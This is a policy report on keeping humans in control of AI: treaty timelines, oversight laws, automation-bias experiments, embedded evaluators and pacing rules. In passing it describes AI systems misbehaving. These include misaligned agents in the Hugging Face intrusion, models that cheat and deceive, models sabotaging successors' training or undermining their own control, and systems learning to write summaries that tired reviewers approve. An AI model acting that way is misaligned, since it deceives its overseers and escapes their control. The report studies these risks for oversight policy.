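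When the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI and Xi urged coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had nevertheless agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways in the same interview. He said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a person being involved.

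A drone that chooses and attacks a single truck has made a military decision, but hardly anyone would call the attack a major operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. For now, the agreement adds a broader but vaguer promise to the one the two countries made about nuclear weapons in 2024. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

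The main obstacle to a stronger agreement may be that Trump thinks his country is winning. Four days after Xi's state visit ended, Trump said of cooperation with China, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). There is some logic in this, since the leading country would lose more from a rule that held both back. But the leading country also has the most to offer in a negotiation, and its lead can disappear. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused the terms and tested its own bomb three years later.

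### The White House commitment

A US federal law could achieve much of what a treaty would, because most frontier AI companies are American. Instead of such a law, these companies have the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump signed at the White House on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

Each company is supposed to set up internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and a team responsible for keeping models from breaking into other systems. It should also hire an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and have a board committee review the reports. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

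Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* reports that it isn't legally enforceable. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "consequences" for companies that break the commitment but didn't specify them. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the companies. Görgen objects that this committee has no defined members or powers, and that no public authority will receive the auditors' reports.

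Public companies also pay their own financial auditors, who report to a committee of the board. This works well enough because the law requires the audit, investors can read the result, and executives who falsify the accounts can go to prison. The White House commitment includes an auditor and a committee but not the legal duties that make them effective.

An audit also has to find problems quickly. An annual audit would probably have missed the 68 days of trouble at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, though a good one might have shown beforehand that nobody was properly monitoring the tests.

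The commitment could still become law. Its text includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start. Legislators could work from a list of measures that six companies had already accepted. But Trump promised the same day not to limit the development of AI, and Johnson called a consensus in Congress "elusive".

The companies may write more detailed rules before Congress does. According to Görgen, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they plan to launch by early 2027. It would define, among other things, how companies report incidents. It could act much faster than a UN conference, since only a few companies have to agree. But the companies would be deciding what the public hears about their own failures.

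### How long two treaties took

Past international agreements on dangerous technologies give some idea of how long one on AI might take. Two of the most successful are the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

| | Montreal Protocol | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | June 1974 | June 1945 |
| Countries sign | September 1987 | July 1968 |
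| Entry into force | January 1989 | March 1970 |
| Time from warning to force | 14½ years | Almost 25 years |

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments took little joint action for a decade. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and 28 months later countries signed the Montreal Protocol.

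Several things made that agreement easier than one on AI would be. A small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Scientists can also detect cheating by sampling the air, a method that would not reveal whether a company had secretly trained a banned AI model. In 2018 they discovered that somebody was producing a banned CFC. Researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

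Most importantly, the ozone layer slowly recovers once people stop damaging it, so the Montreal Protocol wasn't too late even though it took more than 14 years. An agreement on AI that came after a handover wouldn't have this advantage.

In June 1945, before anyone had used nuclear weapons, a group of scientists who had worked on the American bomb, led by James Franck, told their government that using it without warning would start an arms race, and urged international control. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force, five countries had tested nuclear weapons. The treaty recognized all five as nuclear powers and let them keep their weapons. The other countries that joined agreed not to acquire any, with international inspectors checking that they complied. A late agreement on AI might similarly accept whatever control armies and companies had already handed to machines,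 and limit only further handovers.

Even so, the treaty achieved a great deal. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. His prediction may have failed partly because people like him believed it and acted. Predictions that governments will fail to agree on AI could prove wrong for the same reason.

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and the heads of several AI companies signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If an AI treaty took as long after that warning as the Montreal Protocol took after 1974, it would enter into force in late 2037. If it took as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the date would be early 2048. These dates are very rough, and in one respect they are too optimistic, because both are based on treaties that succeeded and many warnings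 never led to a treaty.

### Which comes first

A simple model shows how the two possible events compete. Suppose a handover and an effective agreement happen independently, and that neither becomes more or less likely as the years pass. Call the yearly rate of handover h and the yearly rate of agreement a. In any short period, the chances of the two events are in the ratio h to a, so when one of them finally happens, the chance that it is the handover is

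P(handover first) = h/(h + a)

With h = 0.10 and a = 0.05, the chance is two thirds. The chance that neither has happened after T years is e^(−(h + a)T), which is 22% after ten years. The other 78% splits in the same two-to-one ratio.

| Over ten years | Handover first | Agreement first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.10, a = 0.05 | 52% | 26% | 22% |
| h = 0.05, a = 0.05 | 32% | 32% | 37% |
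| h = 0.10, a = 0.10 | 43% | 43% | 14% |

The rates are illustrative, nobody has measured them, and the value of h is a guess. A rate of 0.05 means an average wait of 20 years, about midway between the waits for the two treaties, but two treaties are far too few to establish the rate.

The model is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting the future. Halving h and doubling a each reduce the chance that handover eventually comes first from two thirds to one half. But the chance of a handover within ten years is 32% if h is halved and 43% if a is doubled. Halving h does better over that period because slower delegation delays handover, which gives diplomats more time to reach agreement.

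The agreement in the model also has to be effective. If governments reached agreements at a rate of 0.05 a year but half were empty declarations, the rate of effective agreement would be only 0.025 a year, and the chance that handover came first would rise to 80%. In the autumn of 2026, declarations came much more often than once every 20 years, and counting them as agreements would make the outlook seem far better than it is.

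Real events would be more complicated. A handover could be complete in AI research while hospitals were still far from one, so rules that came too late for research might still be in time for hospitals. The rates would probably change too. If AI keeps improving at the faster pace METR found at Anthropic, h could rise every year, but the same progress might frighten governments and raise a. The two events also aren't independent, because rules short of a full agreement could slow delegation, and a country that already depended on AI would find it harder to sign anything limiting its use.

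### Whether a disaster would bring agreement

Some people expect governments to act only after something terrible happens. On 9 October 2026, Axios reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately preparing for a public revolt after a catastrophe caused by AI. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that shut down financial services, the internet, or even power and water. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) adds that the executives don't expect Congress to pass any regulation yet, but hope to influence the laws it turns to after such a catastrophe. OpenAI said its exercises covered a range of scenarios and that it considered none inevitable.

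Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is more hopeful. He said the underlying risk that AI wipes out humanity is "actually pretty high", but argued that as the risk rises, people become more likely to rally and prevent that outcome. Neither he nor the executives in the Axios report gave a probability that governments would agree in time.

History partly supports the view that a crisis can push governments to agree quickly. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. By the following August they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union at first kept quiet about the radiation. Within six months, a treaty was in force that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries.

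A crisis seems to help governments finish an agreement much more than it helps them invent one. In both cases, much of the work was done before the crisis. Diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting accidents the year before Chernobyl. The agreements also left out the hardest parts. Underground tests continued because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections to detect them, and the accident treaty required countries to report a disaster but not to run their reactors more safely.

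The Hugging Face intrusion was a small test of the same idea. In the eleven weeks that followed, the UN panel issued its warning, 22 countries made their declaration, the United States and China agreed on an incident channel, and six companies signed the White House commitment. Governments can therefore respond quickly to an AI incident. But none of these responses was binding, and two months later Russia and the United States were still resisting a binding rule on autonomous weapons. The intrusion killed nobody, so it doesn't show what governments would do after an attack that cut off a city's water.

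Suppose a disaster today raised the yearly rate of agreement, *a*, from 0.05 to 0.50 and left the yearly rate of handover, *h*, at 0.10. In the model, the chance that handover came first would fall from 67% to 17% if the change lasted, but only to 44% if people lost interest after one year and *a* fell back to 0.05. A treaty that diplomats had already drafted would have a much better chance of passing within that year.

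Waiting for a disaster is a poor plan even if it would work, because the handover might come first. Suppose disasters arrive at a rate of 0.10 a year and the change in a is permanent. There is then a 40% chance that a handover comes before both a disaster and an agreement, and a 40% chance that a disaster comes first. A handover would still follow one sixth of those disasters, which adds almost 7 percentage points. The total chance of a handover before an agreement is about 47%, and the disasters would also do harm of their own.

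A disaster could also speed up the handover. After a cyberattack that moved too fast for people to stop, a government might let AI systems defend the power grid without human approval. If h and a both rose tenfold, the handover would again be twice as likely as agreement to come first, and one of the two would probably happen within a year.

Another weakness of Pichai's prediction is that it lets everyone wait for someone else to act. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that people in the AI industry often expect regulation to solve the problem, while policymakers expect the engineers to solve it. The page, which describes the world as of August 2025, says governments had not begun to respond seriously. Governments now respond more often and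 at a higher level, but in September Amodei was still asking the Security Council for cooperation while Trump praised the companies for policing themselves.

A handover might happen without a disaster, as in Christiano's slow scenario. The Cuban missile crisis frightened two governments into signing a treaty within ten months, but a slow handover, in which a ministry approves every recommendation its software makes, is unlikely to frighten anyone into an agreement.

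## Rules that reserve decisions for people

Some existing rules already try to prevent a slow handover by requiring that people keep a role in certain decisions.

| Rule | What it requires | Whom it binds | How it is enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No serious decision about a person by machine alone, with exceptions | Organizations that use personal data | Regulators and courts, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
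| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems that people can oversee and stop | Mainly the companies that make them | National authorities from December 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Two governments, by promise only | Nothing |

### Two European laws and a nuclear promise

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way, as the refusal of a loan might. The exceptions are wide. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* explains that an organization may automate such decisions if the person expressly consents,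 if a contract makes it necessary, or if a law authorizes it. The organization must protect the person's rights, for example by letting them ask for a human to intervene. In these cases, a human may become involved only after the automated decision. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 in its own version, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

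The word "solely" creates another gap. A bank could have an officer approve every refusal without reading it, then argue that a person had decided. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023 by ruling, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. Under some official guidance, a decision may also count as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the system too often. But a careful reviewer may agree often because the system is usually right.

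Article 14 of the AI Act covers how companies design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing and courts. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to understand such a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border control.

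These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's delay became law that July. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Several countries had yet to appoint the authorities that will supervise some of these systems. The amendments that delayed the requirements also weakened a duty to train staff, so companies now have to support employees' learning about AI but no longer have to ensure that they understand it well enough.

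Enforcement may be difficult even after 2027. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for "effective" oversight. An inspector can easily check that a system has a stop button, but would find it much harder to check whether the person overseeing the system would know when to press it.

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that China had never said this before. Biden's national security advisor, Jake Sullivan, said that neither country had been about to hand the decision to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t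 give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). So the promise was easy to make and should be fairly easy to keep. But it isn't a treaty, and Russia, which has the most nuclear weapons, isn't part of it.

The statement also covers only the decision, not the advice behind it. Suppose an AI warning system showed 200 incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond. He would have full formal authority, but his choice would depend almost entirely on whether he believed the warning. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning of five American missiles to be false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. That expectation gave him grounds for doubt that did not depend on the warning system.

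### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

Recent experiments suggest that people often miss an AI system's mistakes while feeling sure that they have checked its work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to supervise a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a flaw that the automatic checks missed. Although the instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden flaws (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

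Careful checking took time, as participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the flaw and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Skilled programmers did better than beginners, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

Participants seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but not for long. They fixed a hidden flaw in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task in which the checks had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but the result is discouraging for any office where the AI is usually right, because its reviewers would see long runs of correct work.

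Training doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The advice offered to half the doctors contained deliberate errors on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered error-free advice scored 84.9%. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better on their own.

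*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a follow-up trial in which 72 doctors used the newer ChatGPT-5.1. Some also saw ChatGPT's general record on tests and a traffic light showing each recommendation's accuracy as estimated by three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without the cues. The gain is useful, but it leaves doctors relying on three more AI models to decide when to doubt the first.

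Bad advice can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

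Other studies have found much less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change their answer. On the easier tasks, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice alone, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups. Military training may explain the gap, but the researchers surveyed the public three years before the cadets, when people knew less about AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in only about 7% of cases among pathologists, who were reluctant to accept any suggestion that contradicted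 their first assessment.

When people saw the AI's answer may explain much of this difference. The cadets and pathologists formed their own opinion first, while the programmers received finished work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that reviewers record their own decision first for this reason. Reviews would take much longer because reviewers would have to do the work themselves, and they might then trust their own answers too much. The cadets and the public both rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials.

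None of these experiments lasted for months, as a real reviewing job would. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most studies use artificial tasks and that researchers are only beginning to examine what overseers do at work. But according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity also regard approval fatigue as a core weakness, because users who see too many requests for permission start approving them without looking. Mitchell and colleagues add that companies may use those approvals to train later systems. Such systems could learn to write summaries that tired people accept.

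### One reviewer and a thousand decisions

Even an attentive reviewer can't look at everything. Suppose an AI system in a benefits office makes 1,000 decisions a day, and one person checks them at three minutes each. She can check 160 in eight hours. If 1% of the decisions are wrong, she sees an average of 1.6 of the day's ten errors. If she catches half the errors she sees, which is better than the programmers managed, she stops 0.8 a day, or about one in twelve of the total.

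The office would need seven reviewers to check every decision, and five of the ten errors would still get through.

Reviewers also make mistakes. The one reviewer sees about 158 correct decisions a day. If she overturned 2% of them, she would create about three errors a day while stopping fewer than one. If all errors did equal harm, her work would do more harm than good whenever she overturned more than about one correct decision in 200.

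The office could make better use of her by having the system send her its most doubtful cases. If those 160 cases included eight of the ten errors, she would stop four. Microsoft favors something similar for AI agents, sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. But she would never see errors in cases where the system was confident, and those might be the most dangerous.

Checking a random sample is better for noticing that the system has changed than for catching individual errors. If the error rate rose from 1% to 5%, the reviewer would catch about four errors a day instead of one, and the office should notice the problem within a week or so. That helps only if somebody will stop the system when she reports it.

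Mitchell and colleagues suggest that offices that test reviewers with planted errors give those who miss them a break or more training. They warn that such tests are also workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse. They also recommend that reviewers not benefit from the decisions they approve, and that output targets not punish reviewers for taking their time.

### How oversight rules can protect bad systems

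Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human review can be worse than useless. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on such oversight. He found little evidence to support them, and most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies expect. The promise of human review can therefore lead legislators and the public to accept a system they would otherwise reject. It also shifts blame from the leaders who chose the system to the junior official who failed to correct it.

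One of Green's examples is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court worried about the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. It still let judges consult the software when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. Green argues that if the court didn't trust the software, it should have demanded better software or forbidden its use. He cites evidence that American judges often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, which keeps more people in jail. Police sometimes defer to software too much. In Detroit, they arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong.

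Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a system applies a faulty rule. Its software used a simple formula, not AI. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared the income welfare recipients had reported with their yearly tax records. When the two didn't match, it often assumed the person had earned the same amount in each of the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she received benefits. The formula treated her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so she appeared to owe the government money.

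Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year. The automated scheme sent out roughly that many notices a week, and people had to prove that they owed nothing. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful, and it later agreed to repay more than A$700 million.

An official who checked only the arithmetic would have approved the demand sent to the woman in the example, because the software had applied its formula correctly. That supports Green's argument. But an official who asked her employer for payslips would have found the mistake. The government had introduced the scheme partly to save that work, and dropping this check was one reason human review failed to protect people. Green also acknowledges a study in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors, so reviewers can help when they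 have time and independent information.

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then obtain democratic approval before using it. This might well have stopped Robodebt. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging people's income might not be lawful, and the agency would have had to address that warning in its public justification. The requirement would also delay systems, including ones that would help people. Approval can also go out of date, because a company may replace the model inside a system several times a year.

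### Designs that keep a way back

Governments could ban AI from making some decisions. This works best for rare decisions with irreversible effects, such as launching a nuclear weapon, because requiring a person to make them does little harm. A ban could do more harm when decisions are common. If officials got 3% of 1,000 daily decisions wrong and AI got only 1% wrong, a ban would cause 20 extra mistakes a day. A ban also reserves only the final step for people, so if AI selected the facts and drafted the options, the official might have little left to decide.

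A delay gives people time to object before a decision takes effect. For example, a benefits office could give claimants two weeks' notice before it stopped their payments. If it stopped 100 payments a day, each worth $200 a week, the delay would cost $40,000 a day, nearly all of it paid to people who weren't entitled to it. That might be worth paying to protect the few who were entitled. But a delay helps only if someone uses it to check the decision, and it wouldn't help against a cyberattack that was over in minutes.

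An expiry date makes ending an agency's use of an AI system the default. Legislators could permit the use for three years, after which the permission would lapse unless they renewed it. Before each renewal, they would have to repeat the kind of review Green wants, and the agency would have to be ready to stop using the system. But renewal could become routine. In 2001 the US Congress expanded the government's power to demand business records in terrorism investigations, with an expiry date at the end of 2005. It kept extending the power, with some changes, and didn't let it lapse until 2020.

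Legislators would find it very hard to refuse renewal if nobody could do the work without AI. The agency therefore needs staff who regularly practice doing the work without it, as Mitchell and colleagues also recommend. The colonoscopy studies suggest that doctors lose skill when they use AI, although their findings differ on how much.

If the benefits office decided a random 10% of its cases by hand, at 30 minutes each, it would need about six people, compared with 63 to decide every case. If the AI system failed, those six could handle the 100 most urgent cases each day and help train others. Their decisions would also show whether the AI was still doing better than people. But a manager who needs to save money will probably cut these jobs first.

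Most oversight rules are about the official who uses the system. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that the affected person's ability to understand and challenge the decision matters at least as much. She may know something that neither the system nor the reviewer does, such as when she lost her job. If four of the ten people who received wrong decisions each day appealed, and an official who could reverse the decisions corrected three, appeals would fix almost four times as many errors as the single reviewer. The office would also have to pay to hear appeals against correct decisions.

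Green points out that appeals put the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or money to appeal. People also don't appeal mistakes in their own favor. Some harm can't be undone by the time an appeal succeeds, so a delay is better than an appeal for decisions such as deportation.

An appeal may also correct one case and leave the system that caused the error unchanged. From 2017, members of an Australian tribunal ruled that averaging income couldn't by itself prove a debt under the Robodebt scheme. The government didn't challenge these rulings in court, which might have produced a judgment that applied to everyone, and kept averaging other people's income for more than two years. A tribunal with the power to suspend the method could have stopped this much sooner. But one mistaken ruling by such a tribunal could halt a useful system for hundreds of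 thousands of people.

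## Limits on how fast and how far AI is developed

A reviewer or a tribunal can correct an AI system only if people can tell when it is wrong. That gets harder as the systems improve, so some people want to limit AI development itself. The mildest proposals would let outsiders monitor AI companies. Stronger ones would slow the companies down, and the most drastic would forbid superintelligence.

Some of the demand for limits comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Like the two banks that wanted to keep human approval, many of these companies and countries might welcome a rule that also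 bound their rivals. But the employees asked only for the option of slowing down, and didn't say that anyone should use it yet.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. A badly aligned model could also tamper with its successor's training months before any customer used it. Some dangers depend more on the company than on the model, for example on whether the company monitors every agent.

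Embedded evaluators are meant to close this gap by working inside the company with access close to an employee's. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026) and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The same day, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four groups that will do this work: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months finding out whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. They will examine four claims:

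1. Training didn't reward such behavior.
2. Demanding tests don't provoke it.
3. Models haven't attempted it while OpenAI's own staff were using them.
4. Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

Good evidence for all four claims would make a covert takeover by these models much less likely. But the terms of the pilot make such evidence hard to get. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said no evaluator could read the Slack messages OpenAI's employees send each other.

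These restrictions matter because an evaluator would be more likely to hear about inadequate monitoring in casual conversation with employees than to discover it in a model's test results. Employees had reportedly warned OpenAI's managers about inadequate monitoring months before the Hugging Face intrusion.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's rules on publication. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can tell readers how these restrictions affected its conclusions.

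In early December the two organizations argued in public about how much Apollo would see. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had mischaracterized the initial access and was trying to influence a decision while talks continued (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

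Chen may be right that OpenAI planned to give Apollo more access later. But on the terms Meinke described, Apollo could conclude very little. If a model's training had 20 parts and one of them rewarded subversion, an evaluator who saw one part at random would have a 5% chance of finding the problem. She also couldn't learn from that part how the model had behaved when employees used it.

Transluce has a smaller, six-week pilot with OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce accepts no payment and can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings. Transluce also says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. These disclosures at least help outsiders judge how little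 weight to give a reassuring report.

Embedded evaluation doesn't require a worldwide agreement or even a law, since Anthropic and OpenAI began it without either. Without such rules, though, a company can choose its examiners and decide what they see. According to Faisal, OpenAI says the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models itself. Even if that is true, a law could require companies to grant access and leave the testing to groups like Apollo.

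Evaluators also can't stop what they report on, so they could repeatedly and accurately describe a handover of control to AI while it happened. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators' work may achieve little if companies don't give it much weight in development decisions.

### Slowing the leading companies

Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work and law can keep up. In September, Amodei gave two reasons for it: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

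He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Today's models cheat and deceive in ways that researchers can study. He argued that if slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two, they could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turned the idea into five principles for American law, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

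1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. The government, or testers it licensed, would examine these models. The government could block a model's release, its training or its use inside the company.
3. Every frontier AI company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A significantly more capable model couldn't help to improve the capabilities of later ones until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.
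5. Companies couldn't train or use models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period limits the speed of recursive self-improvement. If a company finishes a model on 1 March and the wait is 90 days, its researchers must use older models to work on the next one until 30 May, though they can use the new model for safety and security work. This gives people three months to find out whether the new model cheats or hides things before it influences its successor. The wait addresses Wiener's worry that a machine may finish its task before anyone understands what it is doing.

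But the rule limits the speed of automated research, not the amount of automation. A company could leave all its research to a 91-day-old model, and nobody would have to approve its decisions.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait. It also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. The company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and no security incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. According to Parekh, Amodei describes these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

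The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published *AI 2040*, has estimated how much such measures would slow progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median delays:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
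| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These estimates assume that companies keep the rule in place as progress speeds up. The figures for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain.

In the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is probably small mainly because the company's other research continues. When pretraining starts in January, it can use any better methods researchers have found since November. The delay still gives Anthropic's security staff six weeks to protect the delayed model.

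### What to measure

To limit AI progress, governments need a way to measure it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen (lower is better). Companies would agree not to go below a certain value until they had, for example, found a replacement for their current method of monitoring models' written reasoning.

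Perplexity is hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models break text into more pieces, called tokens, than OpenAI's do. If two models find a word equally hard to predict, but one treats it as a single token and the other as two, the second has half as much uncertainty per token, so its perplexity is lower even though it predicts no better. Regulators could largely avoid this problem by measuring uncertainty per character.

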